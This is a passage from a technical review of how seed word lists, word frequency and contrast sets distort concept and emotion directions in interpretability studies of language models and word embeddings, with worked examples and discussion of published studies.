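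A list for domestic work includes "mom" and "mum", so a researcher who uses it to test whether a text associates housework with women has already built in part of that association. A list for ugliness includes "fat" and "wrinkled", so texts that often describe older people's bodies will seem to associate older people with ugliness. Crowd workers helped validate the collection containing this list, but they may share the stigma. Antoniak and Mimno accept that a researcher may include such words on purpose to capture a stereotype, but they object to including them unnoticed under a label that suggests something more neutral.

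Readers can check the seed words only if the list is available, and the lists were often hard to find. Some researchers had put theirs at an undocumented web address or only in their code. In more than one project, different sources gave contradictory versions. Antoniak and Mimno could not find the full list for one paper, and for several others they could not tell which list belonged to which experiment. They ask researchers to publish every list in full, label it with the experiments that used it, and explain why they chose the words.

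### The 171 emotion words

Lists for language models are mostly newer, but researchers already copy them from paper to paper. One of the most widely followed comes from Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who used 171 emotion words to study the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They documented it well by the standards of the earlier survey, printing all the words, the 100 story topics and the prompts.

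They do not explain the selection in the same detail. They write that they "generated a list of 171 diverse words", which does not specify the selection rule or whether people or a model proposed the words. The list has "afraid", "frightened", "scared" and "terrified", but not "disappointed", "curious" or "confused". It also has "lazy", "dependent" and "trapped", which describe a trait or a situation as much as an emotion.

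The balance of the list matters because Sofroniew and colleagues compute each emotion's vector by taking the average activation on stories about that emotion and subtracting the average over all 171 emotions. Adding ten more words for fear would move the overall average towards fear and so change every other emotion's vector.

Several groups have reused the list or the method:

- van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, copied all 171 words to study two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B.
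- Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, copied them to study Gemma 2 27B before any training as an assistant.
- Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between The Lines*, kept the method and the story prompt but used 23 emotions and 25 new topics. They compared the testimony of real witnesses with that of a simulator for training lawyers.

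All three used newly written stories. Sofroniew and colleagues had not released theirs, so even copying the seed words exactly does not reproduce the original input.

Hollowell found that reusing a word list can carry over its imbalance. In Gemma, 93 of the 171 emotions fell on the negative half of the main axis, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant. To test whether the model or the list caused this, Hollowell predicted each emotion's position from human ratings of pleasantness, which exist for 161 of the words. The ratings put 101 words on the negative half, and the model put only 88 of them there, so the imbalance comes from the list. Hollowell also reports a median gap close to zero between predicted and actual positions, but this is weaker evidence because ordinary regression makes the gaps average zero.

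### Lindsey's concept words

Other work has taken words from Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the study with vectors for "bread" and "aquariums". Bazzani and Mossing (2026) adapted 58 concepts from it for *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, a paper on models that describe another model's activations in plain language. In one test, they add a concept's vector to the activations of Qwen3-8B and check whether the description mentions the concept.

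Bazzani and Mossing do not list the 58 concepts or explain how they adapted them, although they have released their code. They also built the vectors in a new way, using 64 pairs of passages that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for each concept instead of putting the word into a prompt. Two studies that use the same word can therefore have different vectors for it. They excluded "Xylophones" because steering with its vector did not make Qwen talk about xylophones.

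Concrete words suit this kind of test because a judge can easily tell whether a description mentions bread. Success with concrete words is weaker evidence about a concept such as deception, which a text can express without any characteristic word.

### 360 words and 32 scales from a survey

*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) takes most of its list from research on people. In 1958, psychologists published ratings of 360 words on 20 scales, such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. They chose the scales to "exhaust the semantic space most thoroughly", and the words because their ratings had varied widely in several earlier inventories. A recent survey of 1,750 Americans repeated the ratings and added 16 scales for social qualities, such as free–unfree. Kozlowski and Boutyline left out four scales that were too similar to others, leaving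 32.

This list has the clearest selection rule of the current lists. It also comes with human ratings, so the researchers could check each direction against people's judgments. The correlation between the ratings and the words' positions in two Llama models was above 0.3 on every scale and above 0.8 on the best ones. The selection rule may have raised these correlations a little, because a high correlation is easier to get with words that differ a lot.

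The survey supplied the names of the scales and the words to be rated, but Kozlowski and Boutyline chose the words that define the directions. For each scale, they compiled ten pairs of antonyms, such as good–bad and great–terrible, and averaged the differences. They do not list these 320 pairs in the paper, so the words that most directly determine the directions are the least documented part of the list.

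### When a model writes the texts

In the emotion studies, the seed words only specify which emotion a model should write about. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 stories for each combination of emotion and topic, 205,200 in all, and recorded the activations on those stories. They instructed the model to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting, without using the emotion word or its direct synonyms.

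Claude tends to repeat details in the stories it writes. Sofroniew and colleagues print five randomly selected stories for "nervous" and five for "desperate", and in three of the ten, a character wipes their hands on their jeans.

Subtracting the overall average removes some habits but not others. Suppose that a habit shifts the activation by a vector g, and that it appears in a share pₑ of the stories about emotion e. If p̄ is the average share over all emotions, the vector for e still contains

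(pₑ − p̄) g

A habit that is equally common in all stories cancels out, but if nervous characters wipe their hands more often than proud ones, the gesture becomes part of the "nervous" vector. Writing more stories with the same model does not help, because the gesture's frequency for each emotion stays the same. Sofroniew and colleagues also remove the main directions of variation in a set of emotionally neutral dialogues between a person and an AI, but that step is unlikely to remove a gesture typical of fiction.

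Hollowell's results fit this account. Sixteen vectors for fear and related emotions responded most strongly to many of the same passages, and Hollowell compares them to a "single racing-heart detector". But real fear also makes the heart race, so this result alone cannot show whether the vectors reflect Claude's habits or the emotion.

Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a new set of 205,200 stories and deliberately kept the writer the same. If each model had written its own stories, a difference between models could have come from the stories they wrote or from how they read them. Hollowell therefore limits the conclusion to how Gemma represents emotion as Claude portrays it in fiction, rather than emotion in ordinary text.

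Hollowell read 300 of the stories and judged that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion. This is good evidence that the emotion is there, though from a single reader, but it doesn't show what else the stories have in common.

Hollowell also tested the vectors on text from public datasets, using the 723 documents that activated them most strongly. Vectors that point in similar directions tended to respond to the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two measures. Some of this agreement is automatic, because two nearly parallel vectors give nearly the same scores on any text. A "nervous" vector and an "anxious" vector could also agree because both partly encode sweaty hands.

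Van der Ben and colleagues tested the influence of the writer directly. Apertus and Gemma each wrote nine stories for every one of the 171 emotions, and each model then read both collections. The researchers compared the two main axes of the emotion vectors with human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how intense or activated it is). These are the highest correlations at any layer:

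| Model that read the stories | Model that wrote them | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| Apertus | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Gemma | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.43 |

For arousal, the results depended far more on which model wrote the stories than on which model processed them. With 171 words, a correlation of 0.15 meets the usual threshold for significance at a single layer. Each figure is the best of 31 or 40 layers, so the values of about 0.2 are close to what such a search could find by chance. A researcher with only the Apertus stories might have concluded that neither model has an arousal axis. Valence was clear with both sets of stories.

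Gemma's stories worked better even for Apertus, so their advantage is not simply that a model works best with its own writing. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in the intensity and bodily signs of emotion, but they did not analyse the stories to check. Length may also explain the difference. The Apertus stories average about 215 words and Gemma's about 144, and the researchers averaged activations over the whole story, so a few intense sentences count for less in a longer one.

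Who writes the text can also affect the results when the vectors are applied. In the study by Vetticaden and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the stories used to build the vectors and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the simulated testimony, while the real testimony came from people. The simulated witnesses' emotion scores varied less over time than the real ones', and a principal component analysis largely separated the two kinds of transcript. If the vectors capture writing habits that Claude models share, part of this difference could come from who produced the text rather than from the emotions in it.

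Researchers can avoid using a generated corpus. Kozlowski and Boutyline put each word into four short fixed prompts, such as "Tell me about" followed by the word, and averaged the activations. The four prompts gave similar results. Using fixed prompts removes the influence of a writer's habits, but it measures how a model processes a word it is asked about, which may differ from how it processes a story in which nobody names the emotion.

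### Copying a list or writing a new one

The main argument for copying a list is that it makes results comparable. Hollowell describes an apparent conflict with Sun and colleagues (2026), who used 27 emotions and found no single axis that matched arousal well. Their best correlation was 0.54, while Hollowell's was 0.67 with the full list. When Hollowell repeated the analysis on random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43. Two groups can therefore seem to disagree about models because they used different lists. A fixed list also leaves a researcher less room to try out words until the result looks good.

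The argument against copying is that studies with the same list also share its errors. Suppose that k studies estimate the same quantity. Each has an error from its list, with variance L, and an unrelated error from everything else, with variance E. The variance of their average is

L + E/k if all use the same list

(L + E)/k if each uses an independent list

With L = E = 1, the variance across five studies is 1.2 if they all use the same list and 0.4 if each uses a different one. More studies with the same list cannot bring the variance below 1, however well they agree. Any number of replications with the 171 words could find more negative emotions than positive ones, and their agreement would mostly reflect the list.

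Using the copied list, Hollowell found a correlation of 0.67 for arousal, close to the 0.66 that Sofroniew and colleagues reported. Hollowell still does not count the arousal axis as replicated, because it often disappeared with fewer words and was missing in earlier layers.

A replication is therefore most informative if it runs the old list first, for comparison, and then a new one. The new list has to be independent of the old one in the respect being tested. For example, new emotion words do little to remove the effect of a writer's habits if the same model writes the stories again. Hollowell proposes repeating the study with a different model as the writer, or with short scenes written by people. The outcome is hard to predict, because Van der Ben and colleagues found a strong effect of the writer on arousal, but Hollowell also cites work by Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) in which emotion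 vectors from different datasets could replace one another with little loss.

### Dropping words that fail

Researchers rarely use every seed word they start with, and whether this biases the result depends on why they drop words. If they drop the words with the worst results and report the average of the rest, the average goes up even if the method has not improved.

Excluding "Xylophones" has little effect, since removing one concept that scores zero from a list of about 58 raises an average of 50% to about 51%. Bazzani and Mossing also had a good reason to exclude it. Their score is meant to measure the descriptions rather than the vectors, and a description cannot fairly be expected to mention a concept that the vector failed to add. The same exclusion would be a mistake in a study of how reliably steering works, because that study should count "Xylophones" as a failure.

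Even for their purpose, some bias could remain if researchers dropped many concepts this way. The model that writes the descriptions started as a copy of Qwen3-8B, so the concepts that steering easily brings out in Qwen's text may also be the ones this copy can most easily describe. A list of only those concepts would then make the descriptions look better than they are.

Dropping many words can raise the measured success rate even when steering works no better. Suppose that steering works half the time for each of 40 concepts, and that a researcher tests each one on 20 texts. By chance, some concepts will succeed on 13 texts and others on 7. If the researcher drops the ten lowest and averages the rest, the success rate will be about 55%. On new texts it would return to 50%. To avoid this, a researcher can choose the words on one set of texts, report results on another, and also give the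 result for the full list.

Kozlowski and Boutyline excluded four scales, including trustworthy–untrustworthy because it was too close to true–untrue. One of their main findings is that scales on which people give similar ratings also have similar directions in the model. Near-duplicates would probably have been similar in both respects and made that relation look stronger, so excluding them made the finding harder to obtain.

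## How word frequency enters the direction

Copying, adding or dropping a seed word also changes how common the words on the list are. If a model's vectors vary with a word's frequency as well as its meaning, and the words for a concept are rarer than those in the contrast set, the concept direction partly measures rarity. Researchers have repeatedly demonstrated such an effect in static word embeddings, but the evidence for directions in language models is thinner and mostly indirect.

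### Deriving the error

Suppose that the vector of a word w is

h(w) = s(w) u + b log₁₀ freq(w) f

Here s(w) is how strongly the word expresses the concept, freq(w) is how often it occurs in the training text, and b is how far the vector moves for each tenfold increase in frequency. The concept lies along u and frequency along f, two perpendicular vectors of length one. Averaging over each list and subtracting gives

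v = Δs u + b ΔL f

where Δs is the gap between the lists in average concept strength and ΔL is the gap in average log frequency. The cosine similarity between v and the true direction u is

cos(v, u) = Δs / √(Δs² + b² ΔL²)

In an invented example, Δs is 1, b is 0.3, and the concept words are a hundred times as common as the contrast words, so ΔL, the difference in base-10 log frequency, is 2. Then v = u + 0.6 f, which has a cosine similarity of 0.86 with u and lies 31 degrees away from it. Adding more words does not reduce this angle if the new words have the same frequency gap.

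The table varies the gap and keeps Δs and b fixed. The last column is for two test words unrelated to the concept, one a hundred times as common as the other. It gives the difference between their scores as a share of the difference a full step in the concept (Δs = 1) would make.

| Frequency ratio of the two lists | Cosine with the true direction | Angle | False difference between two neutral words |
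|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.99 | 8° | 9% |
| 10 | 0.96 | 17° | 18% |
| 100 | 0.86 | 31° | 36% |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 42° | 54% |

The size of the error also depends on how the direction is computed, as it did for formality in the earlier two-dimensional example. Frequency gaps that run in opposite directions cancel across pairs in a difference in means, but PCA of the raw pair differences can return the direction of those gaps instead of the concept's.

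### Gender bias in shuffled text

In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2022) tested whether frequency alone can produce a bias score. They scored each word with the WEAT association, using eight female and eight male words as the attributes. In embeddings trained on Wikipedia with two common algorithms, skip-gram and GloVe, frequent words scored as male on average. With GloVe, rare words scored as female.

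The male bias of frequent words could reflect real usage, if common words appear more often in sentences about men. To test this, Valentini and colleagues randomly shuffled the words of Wikipedia and retrained the embeddings, repeating this with five different shuffles. Each word kept its frequency but had random neighbours. The average male bias still grew with frequency, and the effect was large for words that occur more than about 10,000 times. Since the shuffled text contains no associations between words, these scores must come from the method.

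They compared this with a measure based on pointwise mutual information, which uses counts of words that occur near each other:

bias(x) = log [P(x | A) / P(x | B)]

P(x | A) is the probability of finding the word x near one of the female words, and P(x | B) is the same for the male words. Each probability is adjusted for how often the seed words occur, so making the male words more common does not by itself raise the score. The score did not clearly depend on word frequency in either the original or the shuffled text, though it leaned slightly male throughout. It is noisy for rare words and misses synonyms that don't occur near the seed words. Because it is calculated from word counts in a text, researchers cannot apply it to a language model's activations.

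Valentini and colleagues suggest that the embedding scores reflect the unequal frequencies of the gender words. In their Wikipedia text, "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times. The geometric mean of their published counts is about three times as high for the male list as for the female one. Much of the gap comes from "hers", which occurs only 5,706 times. Without it, the ratio falls to 1.8.

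### Making "he" rarer

In a second study from the same group, *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022), Valentini, Sosa and colleagues changed the frequency of one seed word directly. They measured gender bias with "she" and "he" as the only seed words, and randomly removed sentences containing "he" until about 1 million, 100,000 or 10,000 occurrences remained, while "she" still occurred more than 3 million times. Random removal leaves the share of "he" contexts that mention a word such as "war" about the same, so a good measure of association should hardly change.

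GloVe scores changed enough to reverse rankings. Once "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" could score as more male than "wrestler". Frequent words moved towards the more frequent seed word, and rare words towards the rarer one. Skip-gram scores changed mainly for very frequent words. With FastText, every word eventually scored as female, so a high female score was little evidence about the word itself. The researchers found much the same patterns with the seed pairs "african" and "european", and "rich" and "poor".

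The effect of frequency depends on the algorithm, so no single correction works for all embeddings. It depends little on the training settings. Valentini and colleagues trained embeddings on shuffled text with 78 combinations of settings, and the similarity of two words varied with their frequencies under every combination.

### Rare seed words depend on few passages

A rare word also has a less reliable vector, because the algorithm learns it from fewer sentences. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet et al. (2019) developed a way to estimate how removing any document would change a WEAT score. They applied it to 20 years of New York Times articles and a test that compares science and arts words with male and female words. When they removed sets of articles, the log of a word's frequency explained 83% of the variation in how far its relative position moved. "Astronomy"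 and "hers" were the rarest words on the test's word lists, and many of the most influential articles dealt with astronomy or contained "hers".

A list's average gives each word the same weight, so "hers" counts as much as "she" even though its vector is based on far fewer sentences. Brunet and colleagues reversed a WEAT effect of 1.14 by removing 0.07% of the articles, which they had selected for their influence. Across all their tests, removing a randomly chosen set of documents changed the score significantly in only 2 of 36 cases. Together, these results are strong evidence that someone could manipulate the measure through its rare words, but weaker evidence that ordinary variation in the text would reverse the effect.

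### What frequency does to activations

Word frequency is useful to a language model because a common word is a reasonable guess when the context gives few clues. A model scores each possible next token by comparing its final activation with a stored vector for that token. In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) fitted a single direction along which these vectors reproduce the tokens' log frequencies. The fit was good in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models from 0.4 billion to 405 billion parameters, and poor in untrained models. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) had reported a related direction and found that models learn token frequency very early in training.

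The size of the final activation's component along this direction depends on the context. In Wikipedia passages, the component was large at the beginning and shrank as the text supplied more information. In shuffled passages, it stayed large. A seed list made of texts could therefore introduce a frequency difference even when its words are well matched. If the prompts for a concept are specific and those in the contrast set are vague, their final activations will probably differ along this direction. However, Liu and colleagues define the measure only for the last layer, and most concept directions come from middle layers. The measure also concerns the token the model is about to produce, which may not be as common as the seed word it has just processed.

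Earlier work on the vectors of seed words themselves points to a different distortion, in which cosine similarity understates how close in meaning two uses of a frequent word are. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) examined BERT, an early language model, using pairs of sentences that share a word. Experts had judged whether the word had the same meaning in both sentences. For the most frequent tenth of the examples, the experts found the same meaning in 54% of pairs, while a threshold on cosine similarity classified only 25% as having the same meaning. Frequency still affected cosine similarity after the study controlled for the number of dictionary senses.

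A frequent word's vectors are more spread out than a rare word's. Zhou and colleagues took ten sentences for each of 39,621 words and computed the smallest sphere that contains all ten vectors. The sphere's radius had a correlation of 0.62 with log frequency. The derivation above does not cover this case, because it assumes that frequency shifts a vector along a line. Adding a linear frequency term to a model of human similarity ratings raised the explained variance only from 44.3% to 44.6%. The pattern is also the opposite of the one in static embeddings, where two frequent words tend to have a higher cosine similarity than other pairs. A researcher who builds directions from single words will probably need more sentences for a common seed word before its average vector stabilizes.

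Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, found that the vectors of uncommon first names vary less between contexts than those of common names. They concluded that the models overfit uncommon names to the few contexts in which they occurred. A direction built from rare names may therefore reflect those few texts more than the group the names are supposed to represent. The paper also claimed that the models process rare names more heavily from layer to layer. Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, traced this result to a bug and found no significant correlation after fixing it.

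### Words split into several tokens

Frequency also matters because of the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Its vocabulary is limited, so it tends to keep common words whole and split rarer ones. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) gives the example of "Ostriches", which becomes "O", "str", "ich" and "es", but some fairly ordinary words are split too, such as "bury", which becomes "b" and "ury". In the paper, models generally did worse on tasks when the tokeniser split at least one input word.

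When a word is split into several tokens, the researcher has to decide where to record the activation. The model has to reassemble the meaning from the pieces, so recording too early misses most of the word. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studies this process by artificially splitting words such as "table" and recording at the last piece. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) compared ways of recovering a word's direction from its pieces. It took 500 words that are single tokens in five models, split each in two, as in "air" and "port", and tried to identify the intact word's direction among all 500. Simply using the first piece or the mean of both pieces succeeded at most 66.8% of the time. The paper's more elaborate method of deriving a vector from the pieces succeeded 98.0 to 99.8% of the time.

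These were artificial splits of common words, so the exact figures may not apply to words that the tokeniser always splits. Still, if most concept words in a list are split and most contrast words are whole, the resulting direction is likely to partly separate whole words from fragments. Liu and colleagues found that the two kinds of token form visibly separate branches among the output vectors of the larger Llama models.

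The risk of word frequency entering the direction is smaller when a generator expands labels into stories, as in the emotion studies. If the stories leave out the label, its frequency and tokens do not directly affect the activations. However, the words in the stories can still differ in frequency from one emotion to another.

### Whether a direction forms at all

The studies so far assume that the model has a direction for the concept and that a poor list only distorts it. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked whether frequency also affects which linear representations form. They studied factual relations, such as a country's largest city, in two OLMo models and GPT-J. For each relation, they used eight examples to build one linear formula that approximates how the model computes the answer from the subject.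 They used the formula to edit a subject's activation and checked whether the model gave a different subject's answer, for instance that Miles Davis played the guitar.

The success rate of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often subject and answer occur together in the training data. Regardless of the stage of training, relations reliably reached an average success rate above 90% once their pairs had occurred together about 1,000 times in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. Stars and their constellations occur together only about 21 times on average, and the edit worked in 44% of these cases, although the larger OLMo answered 84% of the questions correctly when given five examples. A model can therefore give the right answers without representing a relation in this simple form.

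If the same holds for concepts, no seed list would produce a clean direction for a concept that rarely appears in the training text, and a researcher might wrongly blame the seed words. But a formula that maps countries to cities differs from a direction for honesty, and Merullo and colleagues left non-factual relations to future work. They also observed a correlation without changing the training data.

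### A steering vector built from frequency

The closest thing to a direct test of frequency in a steering vector is a side result in Andric's *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States* (2025). Andric derived 20 axes from brain recordings of people listening to stories, then mapped the activations of TinyLlama, a small open model, onto them. One axis had a correlation of 0.51 with log frequency across 13,632 words. Log frequency was among the inputs used to build the axes, so this correlation does not show that frequency can be recovered from the brain recordings alone. When Andric left log frequency out, the correlation reported for this axis dropped to 0.19.

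For comparison, Andric built a difference-in-means vector from the 50 most frequent and the 50 least frequent words. Steering TinyLlama with this vector shifted the word frequency of its output by 1.67 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 for the brain-derived axis and almost nothing for a random direction. Two word lists that differ in frequency can therefore produce a direction that changes how common the model's words are.

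The direct evidence is limited to Andric's comparison, which used one small model and lists designed to have an extreme frequency gap. A direct test for honesty would build one direction from common words and another from rare words with similar meanings, then compare what the two detect and how they steer the model. Until someone does this at scale, the claim that the moderate gap in an ordinary list distorts a concept direction is only an inference from static embeddings, BERT and this one extreme case. The value of b in the middle layers of a current model is unknown, so the angles in the table above only illustrate what could happen.

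Andric also found that the two frequency vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.01, yet both change the same property of the output. In TinyLlama at least, frequency does not lie along a single axis f, which makes it harder to remove.

### Matching the lists

The most direct remedy is to choose seed words so that ΔL is zero. Valentini and colleagues suggest using lists with similar average frequencies, but note that balancing every word at once is difficult. They also suggest duplicating documents before training, which is not possible for a language model that has already been trained.

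*FreqBLiMP* (2026), a benchmark of grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs, controls word frequency in a way that would also suit seed lists. It draws words from fixed windows on the Zipf scale, where each point is a tenfold difference in frequency and 3 is about one occurrence per million words. It checks the frequency of the exact form in the sentence, since "walks" and "walked" can differ. A researcher who builds a direction should also match the number of tokens. Matching within each pair is safer than matching only the averages, because PCA can pick up frequency gaps that cancel out in the mean.

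Matching seed words on frequency can change the concept itself. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* that positive words are generally more common than negative ones. Matched lists of pleasant and unpleasant words therefore need unusually rare pleasant words or unusually common unpleasant ones, which may be less typical examples. Matching also shrinks the list. Only 330 words remained after Andric matched words for living and non-living things, though the two groups still differed clearly on another of the brain-derived axes.

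### Regressing frequency out

A researcher can instead keep the list and correct for frequency statistically. Van Loon and colleagues did this in a study of 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. They computed a WEAT score for anti-Black bias in each area and related it to five other measures, such as the area's average result on the Implicit Association Test. The table gives the strength of each relation, first alone, then with standard controls such as poverty, education and population density, and then with only the frequency of Black names relative to White names as a control:

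| Measure | No controls | Standard controls | Relative name frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Explicit bias | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.18 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

All the relations in the first two columns are statistically significant, and none in the last column is. Van Loon and colleagues conclude that the WEAT score was only a noisy measure of how rare Black names are in the tweets. The drop from 0.22 to 0.06 for implicit bias supports this conclusion well. For segregation, the estimate is the same with standard controls as with name frequency, so its loss of significance is weak evidence for an effect of frequency in particular.

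The correction may also remove a real association, because name frequency closely follows the share of Black residents, which could affect attitudes and the way people write. Regressing frequency out of the vectors has the same problem. Suppose pleasantness really rises by 0.2 for every tenfold increase in frequency across the vocabulary. The regression attributes this trend to frequency and subtracts it, so a common pleasant word scores 0.4 too low relative to a pleasant word that is a hundred times rarer.

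### Projecting a component out

The third remedy removes everything that lies along a suspected frequency direction g, using

h′ = h − (h · g) g

where g has length one. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, added such a step to the debiasing method of Bolukbasi and colleagues. They had found that using the sentences with "boy" twice in the training text changed the length of the boy–girl difference by 5.8%, but that of man–woman by only 1.8%. They therefore removed one of the main axes of variation before computing the gender direction. In a test of which person a pronoun refers to, a system with untouched vectors scored 29.0 points higher on stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones. The original debiasing method reduced this gap to 19.7 points, and the extra step reduced it to 7.7.

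This is a good result for debiasing but weak evidence about frequency. Wang, Lin and colleagues removed each candidate axis in turn and kept the one whose removal best hid the difference between male and female words. That rule can select an axis that carries gender itself. It would be the wrong rule for measuring a concept, because it favors axes whose removal hides the concept.

Removing components can also increase a measured bias. In *VAST*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) tried to separate meaning from other structure in language-model vectors, and 8 of 10 WEAT tests then showed stronger stereotypes. The cleaned vectors also agreed better with human judgments of word similarity, which suggests that the step removed more noise than meaning. Sofroniew and colleagues make a similar correction when they remove directions found in neutral dialogues.

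Removing g from the concept direction is safer than removing it from the activations of a running model, because the model may need the frequency information. Liu and colleagues found that weakening the frequency component in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to 65% of its strength reduced errors on school mathematics problems by 14.3%, while strengthening it made the model less accurate. Removing g from the activations to clean up a measurement could therefore also change how well the model reasons.

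Removing the frequency direction g from the concept direction can introduce a new error if the two are not perpendicular. If the angle between them is 60 degrees, the projection turns a correct concept direction by 30 degrees, about as much as the hundredfold frequency gap did in the invented example.

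## How the contrast set decides what is measured

After matching the seed words on frequency, a researcher still has to choose a contrast set. In a difference in means, μ₊ − μ₋, μ₊ is the mean for the examples of the concept and μ₋ is the mean for the contrast set, so both sets affect the direction equally. For honesty, the contrast could be lying, honest mistakes or silence, and each gives a different direction even if the honest texts stay the same.

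In an invented example, activations have three entries. The first is 1 for a true claim, −1 for a false claim and 0 for no claim. The second is 1 if the speaker means to mislead, and the third is 1 if the speaker makes any claim at all. An honest, correct statement is then (1, 0, 1), a lie is (−1, 1, 1), an honest mistake is (−1, 0, 1) and silence is (0, 0, 0). The table gives the direction from each contrast and the score it assigns to each text:

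| Contrast | Direction | Honest statement | Lie | Honest mistake | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | (2, −1, 0) | 0.89 | −1.34 | −0.89 | 0 |
| Honest mistakes | (2, 0, 0) | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Silence | (1, 0, 1) | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three directions give the honest statement the highest score, so each would pass a test on its own training texts. But the second does not separate lies from mistakes, and the third does not separate lies from silence. Even the first gives an honest mistake two thirds of a lie's score, because both are false.

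### Subtracting a related concept

Some concepts have no obvious opposite, and researchers then often subtract a pool of other texts. Let p be the shift in average activation from neutral texts to texts about pain, and f the shift from neutral texts to texts about fear, both scaled to length one. With a purely neutral contrast set, the pain direction is p. If a share q of the contrast set is about fear and the rest is neutral, the direction becomes

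v = p − q f

With ρ for the cosine similarity between p and f, the similarity between the new direction and fear is

cos(v, f) = (ρ − q) / √(1 − 2ρq + q²)

The pain direction becomes less similar to the fear direction as more of the contrast texts are about fear. If ρ is 0.58, the similarity drops to 0.42 when a fifth of the contrast texts are about fear, to 0.10 when half are, and to −0.46 when all are. The model and the pain texts are the same in every case, so this drop is not evidence that the model represents pain and fear separately.

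Related concepts in the pool add to the effect. If the pool also contains texts about anger, and anger resembles fear, subtracting anger removes some fear too.

### The pain axis

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a pain direction in 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They note that pain has no clean opposite, since a person who is not in pain isn't necessarily calm or cheerful. They therefore wrote 200 sentences, 20 in each of ten categories. Five categories describe pain: physical, psychological, social, moral (being forced to act against one's values) and cognitive (lasting confusion or repeated failure). The other five are controls: fear, negative emotion (mainly anger and disgust), bad states of the world, harmless bodily sensations and neutral statements.

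Every sentence ends with "I feel:", and the researchers recorded the activation at the colon. They subtracted the average activation for the controls from the average for the pain sentences to get a direction. They then removed from it the main axes of variation among the controls, enough to explain half of the variance. They did this for two versions of the list, one with rigid sentence templates and one in freer language, and used the freer one for most experiments.

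The direction separated pain from the controls with an AUROC between 0.93 and 1.00 in every model. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) found that static word embeddings reach 0.85 to 0.88 on the same task, so the result is weak evidence for anything specific to language models.

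To check whether the direction just measures unpleasantness, Tagliabue and colleagues compared it with directions for fear and negative emotion. They built those two by subtracting only the neutral sentences. They then repeated the comparison with the same baseline for every direction, in the 23 models with usable data:

| Cosine similarity | Pain minus all controls, others minus neutral | All minus neutral | All minus all controls |
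|---|---|---|---|
| Pain and fear | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Pain and negative emotion | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Pain from the two versions of the list | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

The algebra above accounts for a good part of the difference between the first two columns. Suppose that all the shifts have the same length and that only fear and negative emotion, each a fifth of the pool, are related to pain. With a neutral baseline, the cosine between fear and negative emotion was 0.66. Subtracting the pool then lowers the similarity of pain to fear from 0.58 to 0.32, and its similarity to negative emotion from 0.77 to 0.57. This calculation leaves out the sentences about bad states of the world and the second removal step, which presumably explain much of the remaining difference.

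Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that pain shares a substantial component with fear and negative emotion, and that what remains after removing it is distinct and consistent across models. The neutral baseline supports the first claim well. The low values of 0.12 and 0.21 are poor evidence for the second, because this construction would lower the similarity for almost any concept related to fear.

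The choice of controls also shows in the words the researchers got when they decoded the direction into vocabulary. The pain end included "hurt", "shame" and "worthless". The other end included "calm" and "relaxed", but also "fear" and "concern". Few people would call fear the opposite of pain, but the controls the researchers subtracted included fear sentences.

Properties missing from the controls can remain in the direction. The control pool contained no sentences about sadness or injuries. Sadness has the largest remaining similarity to the pain direction, at 0.38. Sentences about painless injuries scored well below pain but above all the other controls in every model.

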